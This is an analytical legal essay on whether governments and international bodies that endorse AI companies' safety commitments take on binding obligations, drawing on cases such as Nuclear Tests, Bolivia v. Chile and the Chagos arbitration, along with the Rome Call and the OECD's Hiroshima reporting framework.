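If G wrote that it "supports performance", G owes nothing, because the phrase is only a soft comfort letter. It would matter only if it was false when G wrote it, for example because G was already paying C to skip the audit.

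If G wrote that it "will ensure performance", it made a promise, and how much it owes depends on how much C owes. If the pact binds C, G is in breach as soon as C starts training, and owes A and B the $700 million that C owes them. If C pays $100 million of that, G's debt falls to $600 million. If the pact limits C's liability to $50 million for each partner, G normally owes only $100 million in total. If the pact does not bind C, G probably owes nothing, unless A and B can show that G promised the result on its own account. They have some chance of showing this, since "will ensure" is much firmer than a bare title. Between states, "ensure" may create a weaker duty. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea interpreted a state's responsibility "to ensure" that mining companies obey the rules as a duty to make adequate efforts, not to succeed every time.

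If G wrote that it "will pay up to $500 million if C trains before audit", G owes the money because C did train before audit. This is true even if the pact doesn't bind C, or if C has a good excuse, such as an auditor who never turned up. The words "up to" suggest that G pays for proven losses, and since the losses here exceed $500 million, the full amount is due. G didn't specify how A and B would divide the money. If they divided it in proportion to their losses, A would get $300 million and B $200 million.

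| G's words | If the pact binds C | If the pact does not bind C |
|---|---|---|
| "supports performance" | Nothing | Nothing |
| "will ensure performance" | $700 million, less anything C pays and subject to any cap on C's liability | Probably nothing |
| "will pay up to $500 million if C trains before audit" | $500 million | $500 million |

None of the three wordings names the people G is making the promise to. A and B have the best argument, because they signed the same page and waited for their audits. Their waiting would also count as something given in return for G's promise. The governments that delayed their own rules have a weak argument, because G did not offer to cover their losses. If G had made the payment promise to State W in a treaty, W could demand that G pay, but A and B would probably have to rely on W to make that demand.

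The minister in fact wrote only "guarantor". A and B could cite a 1989 New Zealand case, described by Ellinger, in which a managing director wrote to his company's creditors that he "personally guarantees" their payment. The court made him pay, although he had named no sum. If the pact binds C, A and B could argue that G used the same word and should be treated the same way. G would answer that the director was writing to creditors about debts that were already due, while a foreign minister at a signing ceremony uses the word as diplomats do, and that A and B could have asked for a figure, as any bank would have. G's answer seems the better one, but G could not safely rely on it with $700 million at stake. G could easily have added the word "moral", as the negotiators did at Lomé.

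## Endorsement as the endorser's own promise

A state can bind itself by a unilateral declaration, without a signature, a counterparty or anything in return. State E signed nothing, but its foreign ministry issued a statement welcoming the three-company pact. That makes E neither a party to a treaty nor a guarantor. But if the statement was a binding unilateral declaration, E owes a duty of its own, which it could break even if all three companies kept the pact.

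### How France bound itself in 1974

The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). France had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in most years since 1966. Australia and New Zealand brought separate cases in May 1973. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not attend the hearings. In June 1973 the Court indicated that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia, but France carried out two more series of tests.

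While the cases were pending, French officials made a string of statements about their plans.

| Date in 1974 | Form | Substance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Communiqué from the president's office | France would be "in a position" to move to underground tests after that summer's series |
| 10 June | Diplomatic note to New Zealand | The coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events" |
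| 25 July | President's press conference | He had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last |
| 16 August | Defense minister's television interview | The government had done its best to make the 1974 atmospheric tests the last |
| 25 September | Foreign minister's speech to the UN General Assembly | France had taken steps to continue its program underground from the next year |
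| 11 October | Defense minister's press conference | There would be no atmospheric tests in 1975 |

The word "promise" does not appear in these statements. Australia's attorney-general told the Court that the June communiqué was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking", and in September he told the Australian Senate that France was still reserving the right to test in the atmosphere. The Court disagreed. It found that France had bound itself to stop, and held by nine votes to six that Australia's claim therefore no longer had any object. This was an odd outcome, since Australia stood to benefit from a promise but had denied that there was one, and France had never said that it was making one. The judges said that they had to form their own view of what France meant.

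The judges reasoned that a public statement, spoken or written, binds a state if the state intends to be bound, and that no other state needs to accept it, reply to it or give anything in return. A president's public statements on such a matter are acts of the state, and the judges held that his statements and those of ministers acting under his authority "constitute a whole". They had good reason to read the statements together, because the words "in the normal course of events" in the June note left France a way out, but the president did not repeat them in July. When someone at the defense minister's October press conference remarked that he had not used them either, the minister agreed. The Court concluded that whatever proviso those words implied no longer applied. France had addressed the whole world and had to assume that other states might rely on what it said, so it could not keep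 an unspoken power to change its mind arbitrarily.

The weakest part of the judgment is its finding that France intended to bind itself. France had always maintained that its tests were lawful, and one of the dissenting judges, Federico de Castro, thought that France regarded its statements as political. The finding was also convenient because it spared the Court from deciding whether the tests were legal. The judges said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively, but their interpretation of France's statements does not seem very restrictive.

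Even so, the French statements differed from most endorsements in that they concerned France's own conduct and anyone could tell whether France had complied. The duty also covered only what the statements said. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, and the Court refused because the 1974 judgment had dealt only with atmospheric tests.

### The Guiding Principles of 2006

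In 1997, the International Law Commission began studying when a state's unilateral statements might bind it. The work ended with its *Guiding Principles applicable to unilateral declarations of States* (2006), ten short principles with commentaries. They are not a treaty, but the UN General Assembly took note of them and commended their dissemination, according to the Commission's own record of the project. The International Law Commission (2006) explained that its members disagreed over how much unilateral behavior the subject covered, so they confined the principles to formal declarations made with the intention of creating obligations. They accepted that less formal conduct, and sometimes even silence, might also bind a state.

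The first requirement is a public declaration that shows the will to be bound, judged by its content, the circumstances and the reactions of others. In April 1995, for example, the five permanent members of the Security Council made statements to the Conference on Disarmament as nuclear powers, and states without nuclear weapons questioned whether these were binding. The International Law Commission thought the content of the statements supported those doubts. Similarly, if other governments treat an AI endorsement as ordinary diplomatic approval, that is evidence that the endorser did not make a promise.

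In 1957, a year after nationalizing the Suez Canal, Egypt publicly declared how it would run the canal. It called the declaration an international instrument and registered it with the United Nations. Registration does not make a document binding, but a government that takes these steps probably intends to be bound.

Besides the head of state, head of government and foreign minister, other ministers and even some officials may have authority to bind a state in their own fields, so a technology minister could well be able to commit it to AI audits. A government cannot safely rely on its own constitution to free it from a promise made on its behalf. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes archipelago. The note was later set aside under Colombian law because he had lacked the power to make such a commitment, but Colombia did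 not challenge its validity internationally.

The form of a promise hardly matters. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that his statement bound Norway. It is disputed whether this was a truly unilateral act, since Denmark had raised the matter first, but the case shows that a minister's spoken assurance can bind the state.

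A state can address its declaration to the whole world, to particular states or to "other entities". When King Hussein gave up Jordan's claims to the West Bank in 1988, he was addressing the international community, Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization at the same time.

Principle 7 is the biggest obstacle to enforcing an endorsement. The declaration must be in "clear and specific terms", and any doubt about the scope of the obligation is resolved in favor of the state that made the declaration. The text carries the most weight. The Commission recommends particular caution when a declaration has no specific addressee.

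A state cannot arbitrarily revoke a declaration that binds it. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration says about ending it, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Suppose a government has promised to audit every frontier model trained on its territory. It could withdraw fairly easily if it had reserved the right to do so after two years' notice. Withdrawal would be harder to justify if neighboring states had closed their own audit offices because of the promise. The government might be released if a new way of training models made the audits impossible, but a change of ruling party would not normally be enough.

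### Statements that did not bind Mali and Chile

Mali and Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso) fought over their border in December 1974, and the Organization of African Unity set up a commission to mediate. In April 1975, Mali's president told Agence France-Presse that his country could not justify fighting over a scrap of territory 150 kilometers long. He said that even if the commission decided that the border ran through Bamako, Mali's capital, "my Government will comply with the decision".

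Burkina Faso later argued that this had bound Mali to the commission's findings. Mali replied that the remark was "a witticism of the kind regularly uttered at press conferences". In *Frontier Dispute* (1986), a chamber of the International Court of Justice held that the remark had no legal effect in the case. The speaker had the authority to bind Mali, he spoke publicly, and his wording was on its face very firm. But he had addressed nobody in particular, which called for even greater caution than in the French case. The judges also reasoned that France could hardly have negotiated a settlement with Australia without undermining its position that the tests were legal, so it could commit itself only through a unilateral statement. Mali and Burkina Faso, however, could have signed an agreement to accept the commission's conclusions, and they had not.

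That last point cannot be a general rule, because almost any state can sign an agreement, and if this always counted decisively against a declaration, hardly any would bind. But it does count against most AI endorsements, because the governments that attend AI summits regularly negotiate texts with each other and could write a binding one.

The same reasoning applies to State W, whose minister might have told reporters at the signing ceremony that his government would ensure that all three companies complied with the pact. He has the authority to bind W, and the remark concerns W's own conduct. But he made it to the press, it does not specify what W would do, and W could have put the promise in the pact he had just signed as a witness. A tribunal would probably find the remark not binding, like the Malian president's. W would more likely be bound if the minister had repeated it in a letter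 to other governments.

Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in the War of the Pacific and accepted the new border in a treaty of 1904. Over the following century, Chile repeatedly said it was willing to discuss giving Bolivia an outlet to the sea. In 1919 it said it was willing "to seek that Bolivia acquire its own outlet to the sea", and in 1951 its president said Chile's constant policy was to listen to Bolivian proposals. In a note of December 1975, Chile identified a strip of land north of the city of Arica that it would be willing to negotiate giving to Bolivia in exchange for an equal area. Bolivia asked the Court to declare that Chile had to negotiate.

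The International Court of Justice (2018) found by twelve votes to three, in *Bolivia v. Chile*, that Chile had no such obligation. It held that Chile's unilateral statements expressed willingness to negotiate but did not undertake to do so, and that nothing in the circumstances suggested otherwise. The 1975 note described the strip precisely enough to draw it on a map, yet Chile had not bound itself to negotiate about it. Likewise, a government that declares itself "willing" to open an AI inspection office in a named city by a named date has made a specific statement but not a promise.

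### The argument that an endorsement binds

The best argument for treating an endorsement as a promise has four premises.

1. The person who made the endorsement can bind the state.
2. The endorsement was public.
3. It shows a clear will to be bound to do something specific.
4. Those to whom the state addressed it are entitled to rely on it.

If all four are true, the state is legally bound to do what it promised. The *Nuclear Tests* judgment supports each step, and the argument applies even if the endorser is not a party to the companies' commitment. The White House Accord of 2026 is a good test because a president signed it. The announcement of the Seoul commitments in 2024 is closer to how governments usually endorse such commitments.

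The first premise holds for the Accord, which Trump signed as president. He may have lacked the power under American law to commit the country without Congress, but that is a separate issue, and the Colombian example suggests that it would not be a dependable defense. The premise probably holds for Seoul too. A government web page is less formal than a president's signature, but the British and South Korean governments made the announcement in their own names, and a minister below the foreign minister may well have authority to speak for the state on AI policy.

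Neither government could dispute the second premise, because Trump posted the Accord on Truth Social and Britain put the Seoul commitments on its website. If a television interview could form part of France's undertaking, a social media post could form part of an American one.

The third premise fails for the Accord. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its wording, and the Accord's duties fall on companies. France's critics knew that France would break its word if it exploded a bomb in the atmosphere. Nothing in the Accord requires the United States to do, or refrain from doing, anything if one of the six companies never hires an outside auditor. Even the sentence about future laws is weaker than Chile's "willing to".

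A president who says "each of our companies are committed to doing this" has not said that the government will hold those companies to it. A chief executive who says "our companies" means the firms whose leaders signed, whereas a president might mean America's companies. An advocate could then argue that the American head of state was vouching to the world for a national industry, but the sentence would still describe a commitment by companies. Where a phrase has two possible meanings, the Guiding Principles also favor the one that leaves the state freer.

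The circumstances also suggest that the endorsement was not a legal promise. The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the lunch, called the Accord voluntary. When someone asked why the rules should not be tougher, Trump answered that the chief executives "love" America. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump's phrase "morally binding" does suggest some intention to be bound, but he applied it to a document that gives the government nothing to do, and "morally" is a strange word for a legal duty.

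The premise fails even more clearly for Seoul, because the British and South Korean announcement only reported what companies had agreed to do and gave the two governments nothing to carry out themselves. The ministers' separate statement the next day is much more like Chile's declarations than France's.

An endorsement could satisfy the third premise if the government added a promise about its own conduct. Suppose Britain had announced in 2024 that it "will not buy any AI system from a company in breach of these commitments, and regards itself as legally bound by this undertaking". That promise would be specific and leave little doubt that Britain intended to be bound. Britain would then owe a duty about its own purchases, but not about the companies' conduct. Governments seldom include such promises in endorsements, so the premise usually fails.

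The fourth premise depends on the third. The Court derived the right to rely on a declaration from good faith, but the declaration must first contain an undertaking. Other governments could rely on the Seoul announcement as an accurate list of the companies that had agreed, but relying on it for more could not turn it into a promise of compliance. The Accord refers to a positive future for "the American people and the world", so one could argue that Trump was addressing other countries, but such a wide audience is a reason for more caution in finding a promise.

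### Whether later statements can add up to a promise

A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that France's statements of June 1974 would probably not have bound it either, and that its undertaking emerged only over the following months. The International Law Commission accepts that a series of declarations with the same general thrust can create a commitment even if none of them would have done so alone. On this view, the day of the ceremony is too early to dismiss an endorsement, because speeches, deadlines and new institutions may follow.

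Bolivia made a similar argument about Chile's century of statements and lost. Chile's counsel answered that "0 + 0 + 0 = 0", and the International Court of Justice agreed that if none of the legal bases created a duty individually, they could not create one together. Daudet (2018), one of the three dissenters, objected in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet* that international law "is not arithmetic". He asked whether senior officials blur the line between an intention and an obligation when they repeat the intention for years. He also doubted that Chile could have thought it was being a good neighbor by raising hopes that it was free to disappoint. But even he found a duty mainly because of three episodes, in 1920, 1950 and the 1970s, which he thought did contain commitments.

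The two judgments can be reconciled because the French statements became firmer over time, while the Chilean statements repeated the same willingness in different words. The French statements concerned one act by one state, and the later ones removed a qualification found in the earlier ones. Later statements can therefore complete or clarify a promise, but repetition alone does not turn approval into a promise. Daudet's worry about insincere diplomacy is fair, but his remedy would also discourage sincere governments from saying anything encouraging during talks.

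Nothing Trump said around the signing comes close to a promise. Hindustan Times reports that he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but named no members and did not specify how it would work. "Considering" is weaker than "willing". The Free Press Journal adds that it was unclear whether the committee's decisions would carry any force.

The legal effect of a deadline depends partly on whose conduct it covers. If a government announces that companies will hire auditors by the end of the year, the date makes the companies' commitment more precise but gives the government no new duty. If the government announces that it will itself publish audit standards by a certain date, it has at least been specific about its own conduct. However, governments often miss such deadlines, and other states do not usually treat the delay as a breach of international law. To create a legal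 duty, the announcement would need some further sign that the government meant to be bound.

State E could acquire a legal duty through its own successive statements. In January its foreign ministry welcomes the three-company pact. In February its technology minister says that E will "normally" inspect large training runs on its territory. In March its president tells the UN General Assembly that, from 1 July, E will allow no run above the pact's level until an independent auditor has reported, and that other countries can count on this. In April a reporter asks the technology minister whether "normally" still applies, and she says that it does not. The January statement would not bind E, but by April E would find it hard to claim that it had only been expressing support.

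E's duty would still be limited to what the president said. E would break its promise if it allowed C to train its model there without an audit in August, but not if C trained the model in another country, even though C's breach of the pact would be just as serious.

### Whether a company could invoke the promise

Companies A and B lost the most when C broke the pact, so they have the strongest motive to hold E to anything it said. The Guiding Principles allow a state to address a declaration to "other entities", which arguably include companies. The Commission's own example, the PLO, gives them little help, because the PLO represented a people with a claim to the territory in question and dealt with governments as a political body, and a software company does neither. Principle 1 also uses the term "States concerned" for those who may rely on a declaration and demand that the state respect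 it.

A company would have trouble finding a forum in any case, because only states can bring contentious cases before the ICJ. A's home state could take up the matter, and it could argue that E owed it the promise directly if E had addressed the promise to the whole world, but it would still need a basis for the Court's jurisdiction. The United States, for instance, withdrew its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in the 1980s, so another government could not sue it there over the Accord merely by alleging that Trump had made a promise. If E had made the promise only to A and B, those two would have to rely mainly on national law.

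Investment treaties offer a narrower route. Many require a state to give foreign investors "fair and equitable treatment", and arbitrators have used such clauses to protect an investor's *legitimate expectations*, meaning those that the state's own conduct entitled the investor to form. Bolivia asked the International Court of Justice to apply the same idea between states. The Court refused because the arbitrators had applied particular treaty clauses, and their awards did not show that general international law contained such a principle. Daudet agreed with the majority on this.

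A company might therefore have a right that a disappointed government lacks. Suppose A is a foreign company covered by an investment treaty with E, and E's technology ministry tells A in a letter that E will license only audited models for the next five years. A builds a $600 million data center in E and spends another $40 million on audits, and a year later E licenses C's unaudited model. A could claim that E had defeated an expectation that E created, and the claim would rest on the letter and the treaty. If A had only E's public statement welcoming the pact, its claim would probably fail.

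### Estoppel and the rival state

Estoppel protects those who rely on a state's clear statement and suffer for it. It differs from a unilateral promise in what one has to prove. A promise can bind from the moment the state makes it, even if nobody acts on it. With estoppel, someone must have acted. In *Bolivia v. Chile*, Bolivia cited the four conditions that an arbitral tribunal had set out in 2015 in a dispute between Mauritius and Britain over the Chagos Archipelago, and Chile did not contest them:

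- The state made clear and consistent representations, by words, conduct or silence.
- It made them through someone authorized to speak for it on the matter.
- They induced the other state to act to its detriment, suffer a prejudice or give the first state a benefit.
- The other state was entitled to rely on them.

The Chagos tribunal found that the conditions were met. Britain had made undertakings to Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and had repeated them for decades, and the tribunal held that Britain could no longer deny that they were binding. Bolivia failed to meet the conditions in its case against Chile. The International Court of Justice found that Chile's expressions of willingness did not point to an obligation, and that Bolivia had not shown that it had changed its position to its own detriment or to Chile's advantage. Daudet, who was otherwise sympathetic, conceded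 that Bolivia could not identify any economic, commercial or other measure that it had taken because of Chile's statements and that was then thwarted when Chile changed its attitude.

Bolivia had argued that estoppel creates obligations for states that never intended to have any. Chile replied that estoppel matters only where it is uncertain whether a state meant to be bound. The Court did not settle this disagreement, but its finding makes Bolivia's theory hard to sustain. If a representation has to point to an obligation, a state that has only expressed approval and is not bound under the law on unilateral promises is unlikely to be bound by estoppel either. Estoppel is most useful when it is unclear whether a state's words commit it to anything and another state has been harmed by relying on them.

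An AI endorsement could produce the kind of loss Bolivia could not show. Suppose State R, a rival of State E, has its own laboratories. After E's foreign ministry welcomes the three-company pact, R orders its laboratories to stop all training above the pact's level for eight months, at a cost of $900 million. C then trains its model in E without an audit and takes the lead. R says it would not have stopped if E had not praised the pact.

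R can satisfy the second condition, because a foreign ministry speaks for its state, and probably the third, but it fails the first. E represented that it thought well of the pact, and it may still think so, so it has not gone back on anything even though C broke its promise. The fourth condition is also a problem for R. A government about to give up eight months in a race with a rival would normally ask the rival what it intends to do. E's statement did not answer that question, and its praise for someone else's promise was a poor reason for R to spend $900 million.

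Now suppose that R did ask, and E's foreign minister replied in writing that E would allow no training above the level on its territory while R's laboratories also refrained. The minister repeated this at two later meetings. R then gave its order, and in the sixth month E licensed C's run. R would have a strong case, because E made a clear and repeated representation about its own conduct to the state that relied on it, and E gained from R's restraint. R might not even need estoppel, since E's letter could be a binding promise on its own, or one side of an agreement that R completed by stopping. Estoppel would matter if E insisted that the letter was only a statement of policy.

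R would still have to prove that it stopped because of E's assurance. If R's laboratories were already short of chips, or its scientists had asked for a pause on safety grounds, E would argue that R would have stopped anyway. A government that slows its laboratories because of a rival's assurance would benefit from recording that reason in the order.

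## Endorsement by international bodies

Organization O's assembly adopted a resolution endorsing the three-company pact. If a state had used the same words, the main question would be whether it intended to bind itself. For an international body, three questions come first: whether it can owe duties in its own name, whether its members gave it power over the subject, and whether the person or organ that spoke had the authority to commit it.

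### When an organization can owe a duty

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for such a death. The court held in *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) that it could, because the UN's members had given it functions that made sense only if it had, in the words of the court's summary, "a large measure of international personality". This did not make the UN a state or give it all of a state's rights and duties. But a body that can hold rights in its own name can also owe duties and break them. The UN could therefore have taken on a legal duty as moral guarantor at Lomé if it had promised to do something specific.

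The International Law Commission drafted the general rules on breach, and the UN General Assembly annexed them to a resolution, *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011). Under Article 4, an organization commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is its own and breaches one of its own obligations. Under Article 11, the obligation must also have bound the organization at the time of the conduct. C's training run therefore cannot put O in breach unless O had separately promised something about it.

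A state can make promises about almost anything, but international organizations "do not possess a general competence", as the International Law Commission put it in its 2011 commentary. The phrase comes from a 1996 opinion in which the International Court of Justice refused to tell the World Health Organization whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. The court held that the agency could deal with the weapons' effects on health, but that the legality of using them was outside its field. An organization may also have powers that its founding treaty does not mention, if it needs them to do its job. A health agency could thus promise to test the diagnostic AI it buys for its own programs, but it would have much more trouble showing that it had the power to guarantee the safety of every frontier model.

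It is also less clear who can speak for an organization than for a state. Under Articles 6 and 8 of the 2011 articles, what an official does in an official capacity counts as the organization's act, even if the official exceeded instructions. Those articles cover responsibility for wrongful conduct, such as a false statement, but not whether an official can create a new duty by making a promise. The Commission's guiding principles on unilateral declarations cover only states. The nearest rule, in the 1986 Vienna Convention, applies to treaties. It requires either a formal authorization or circumstances showing that those concerned treated the person as the organization's representative, in accordance with the organization's rules. A secretary-general lacks the automatic authority of a president or foreign minister, so a government that wants to rely on a secretary-general's promise should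 find out which organ had to approve it.

### The G7 and other informal groups

Like the series of AI summits, the G7 has no founding treaty and no legal personality, so it does not meet the definition of an international organization in Article 2 of the 2011 articles. Without legal personality, the G7 cannot hold legal duties, so a G7 communiqué that "endorses" a code of conduct for AI companies cannot bind it.

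The communiqué can still matter legally, because the seven states can each bind themselves, and so can the European Union, which takes part in G7 meetings and has legal personality. "We" in the text means those eight, and a claimant would have to show that a particular one of them had made a treaty or a binding declaration. If all eight promised to pay for audits, the claimant might have a separate claim against each, and each could raise its own defence.

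Governments can give an informal body legal personality. In its November 2025 resolution on Gaza, the Security Council welcomed a new Board of Peace as a transitional administration "with international legal personality". The governments behind the AI summits have not set up such a body to back companies' commitments.

### What the Security Council means by "endorses"

The Security Council can impose duties on nearly every state, because UN members agree under Article 25 of the UN Charter to carry out its decisions. But much of a typical resolution consists of approval, encouragement and requests, so one has to determine which paragraphs are decisions and whom they bind.

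In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice said that whether a Security Council resolution is binding depends on its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions the Council invoked and other circumstances. In its 2010 opinion on Kosovo, the Court added that the Vienna Convention's rules on interpreting treaties may offer guidance by analogy. *Note on The United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2020) cites this passage. The Court also held in the Kosovo opinion that whom the Council intended to bind must be established case by case.

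Certain verbs usually have certain effects:

| Verb | Usual effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Decides" | Binds UN members | Resolution 2231 on Iran: ending earlier sanctions, with a procedure for restoring them |
| "Authorizes" | Permits something without requiring it | Resolution 2803 on Gaza: a stabilization force |
| "Calls on", "urges" | Recommends, though the context can make it binding | Both resolutions: carrying out the plan that the Council endorsed |
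| "Endorses", "welcomes" | Expresses approval | Both resolutions: the plans themselves |

On 14 July 2015, Iran agreed with the UN Security Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. Six days later, the Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 (United Nations, *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement*, 2015) and urged its full implementation.

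Opinio Juris' *The International Community and the Challenge to the Rule of Law* (2018) argues that the deal became binding on UN members because the Council endorsed it, urged its full implementation and mentioned their duty under Article 25. Iran has made the same argument, adding that the Council attached the deal's whole text to the resolution. If this argument is right, the United States broke a legal duty when it left the deal in May 2018. Hardly anyone claims that the deal was itself a treaty, and the American position has been that it was a non-binding political arrangement, related to the resolution but distinct from it.

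The American reading fits the wording better. Where the Council wanted legal effects, such as ending the old sanctions and providing for their return, it wrote "decides" and cited Article 41 of the Charter, which covers sanctions. It could have used the same verb in the paragraph endorsing the deal. The missile clause also suggests that the Council chose its verbs deliberately. In 2010 it decided that Iran "shall not" carry out certain activities related to ballistic missiles, but in the 2015 text Iran "is called upon" not to. Arms Control Law's *Iran’s Ballistic Missile Launches Do Not Violate UN Security Council Resolutions* (2016) treats this as a change from a binding rule to a non-binding one.

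The snapback procedure for restoring sanctions shows how much force the Council can give an arrangement without making it binding. A participant in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to perform. The sanctions would then return unless the Council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) calls this a "reverse veto". Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A month later, after two draft resolutions to extend the period had failed, they declared the sanctions back in force. Iran, Russia and China replied that the notice was invalid. The two camps still disagreed that December, when Security Council Report (2025) expected Britain, France and the United States to repeat that the restored sanctions were legally binding. The dispute was about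 what states had to do, and nobody suggested that the UN had to compensate anyone for the collapse of a deal it had endorsed.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2803 on 17 November 2025 by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining (Southey 2025, *The Security Council as Architect*). The resolution endorsed Trump's plan for Gaza, acknowledged that the parties had accepted it and called on "all parties" to implement it in full. A JNS opinion article, *UNSC Resolution 2803 and the Comprehensive Plan to End the Gaza Conflict*, infers from the words "endorses" and "calls on", and from the lack of any express reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter, that the Council avoided binding enforcement measures.

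Neither clue is conclusive. In the Namibia opinion, the judges held that Article 25 is not confined to decisions under Chapter VII. They also found states bound by a paragraph in which the Council "calls upon" them to refrain from certain dealings with South Africa. But the Council had just declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal, and the duty to refrain followed from that. The call in Resolution 2803 to implement the plan looks more like a recommendation, because it follows only an endorsement of the plan and a reminder that the parties had accepted it.

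The resolution has other, clearer legal effects. Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803* (2025) examines what authority it grants the United States and its partners, which is a better question than whether the plan is now law. By authorizing an international force, the Council gave states a legal basis for sending troops. The resolution did not oblige any particular state to send them, and neither did the Council's 1995 resolution on Bosnia.

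If the UN Security Council merely endorsed the three-company pact, it would probably impose no duty on anyone. It could instead decide that all states shall prevent companies on their territory from training models above the level set in the pact without an audit. Such a decision would bind nearly every government, including those that opposed the pact. In 2004, the Council similarly required all states to adopt laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. But the United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, could each veto such a resolution.

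### An endorsed text that disclaims new duties

The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states elected by the General Assembly, lacks the Security Council's power to bind states. In June 2011 it endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights without a vote. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor serving as the UN Secretary-General's special representative, had drafted them after six years of research and consultation. They cover states' duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and remedies for victims.

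According to their opening section, nothing in the principles should be read as creating new obligations under international law or as weakening obligations that states already have. A state that had agreed in a human rights treaty to protect people from companies therefore still had to do so, and a state without such a duty did not acquire one. The endorsement contained no words of obligation, so it could hardly give the principles legal force that their own text disclaims.

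When the Human Rights Council endorsed the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011, it also set up a group of five experts to promote them and an annual forum to discuss them. This gave the UN tasks under its own rules but did not make it liable to a worker whose employer ignored the principles. In 2014 the Council voted by 20 to 14, with 13 abstentions, to start negotiating a binding treaty on the same subject. The negotiations were still going on more than a decade later. States would have had less reason to seek a treaty if the 2011 endorsement had already created the duties they wanted.

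The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI is a recommendation. States may later cite such resolutions as evidence that a customary rule is forming, but voting for one does not in itself commit a state to carry it out.

### The FAO's signature on the Rome Call

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) endorsed the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020, when its director-general, Qu Dongyu, signed it. According to Rome Call's *The First Signatories*, the other first signatories were Microsoft's president, Brad Smith; IBM's executive vice president, John Kelly; Italy's innovation minister, Paola Pisano; and Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, for the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life.

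The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) places very few demands on the FAO. Its sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote the ethical use of AI. It sets out six principles, under which AI systems should be explainable, inclusive, impartial, reliable, secure and designed by people who act responsibly. Most of the principles use the word "must", but usually with AI systems as its subject. The principle on responsibility is addressed to "those who design and deploy" AI, which could include the FAO when it uses AI itself. The document mentions sustainable food systems as one use of AI but assigns the FAO no task related to them. It contains no deadline, budget, inspection or complaints procedure.

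Rome Call's *The call*, on the campaign's website, uses firmer language, stating that the signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles. The document Qu signed does not contain those words, and an organizer's later description cannot add a promise on behalf of the FAO. Even if the document had contained them, the FAO would have committed only itself.

The FAO's own accounts also suggest that it did not regard the text as legally binding. Its notice on the day of the signing, *Harnessing AI’s transformative power to make food systems more efficient* (2020), called the text an "ethical resolution". A year later, according to the FAO, Qu said that "we use ethical AI in our work". This is a claim about the agency's own practice, and people can hold the FAO politically accountable if it is wrong. In 2026, DevelopmentAid's *FAO chief urges AI to serve rural communities and shared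 prosperity* quoted him as saying that the FAO had been "honoured" to accept Pope Francis's invitation to sign, which is not how an agency usually describes taking on a legal liability.

The FAO would have been within its powers to make a promise about its own AI. If Qu had signed a commitment that the FAO "shall audit every AI system used in its crop forecasts each year", a tribunal could have treated that as a duty, subject to the rules on who may commit the agency. A promise to audit IBM's products for banks might have exceeded the FAO's powers, because it would have had little to do with food and agriculture.

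### The OECD's reports on the Hiroshima code

An endorser that also monitors a commitment takes on more tasks and can therefore fail in more ways. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 launched a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. It then asked the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, to find ways of monitoring how far companies voluntarily adopted the code, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Twenty organizations from ten countries took part in a trial between July and September 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. Companies and other organizations have been able to submit public reports since February 2025.

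The OECD published 25 reports in 2025 and launched a simpler questionnaire on 28 May 2026. By then, more than 50 organizations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* analyzes the 31 reports submitted between June and September 2026. Four more appeared in November, bringing the year's total on the OECD's public list to 35 by the end of that month. The list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Mistral and SoftBank had pledged in May, but the list had no 2026 report from either. Participation is voluntary and the OECD was still inviting reports, due by 15 January 2027, for its next analysis, so neither company had missed a legal deadline.

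The OECD does less checking than the word "monitor" suggests. In its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the secretariat commits to checking that an organization is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance". The public list carries a similar disclaimer and adds that recognition under the scheme's brand does not endorse a company's practices or certify that it complies with the code. The European Commission, by contrast, formally assessed the EU's AI code of practice.

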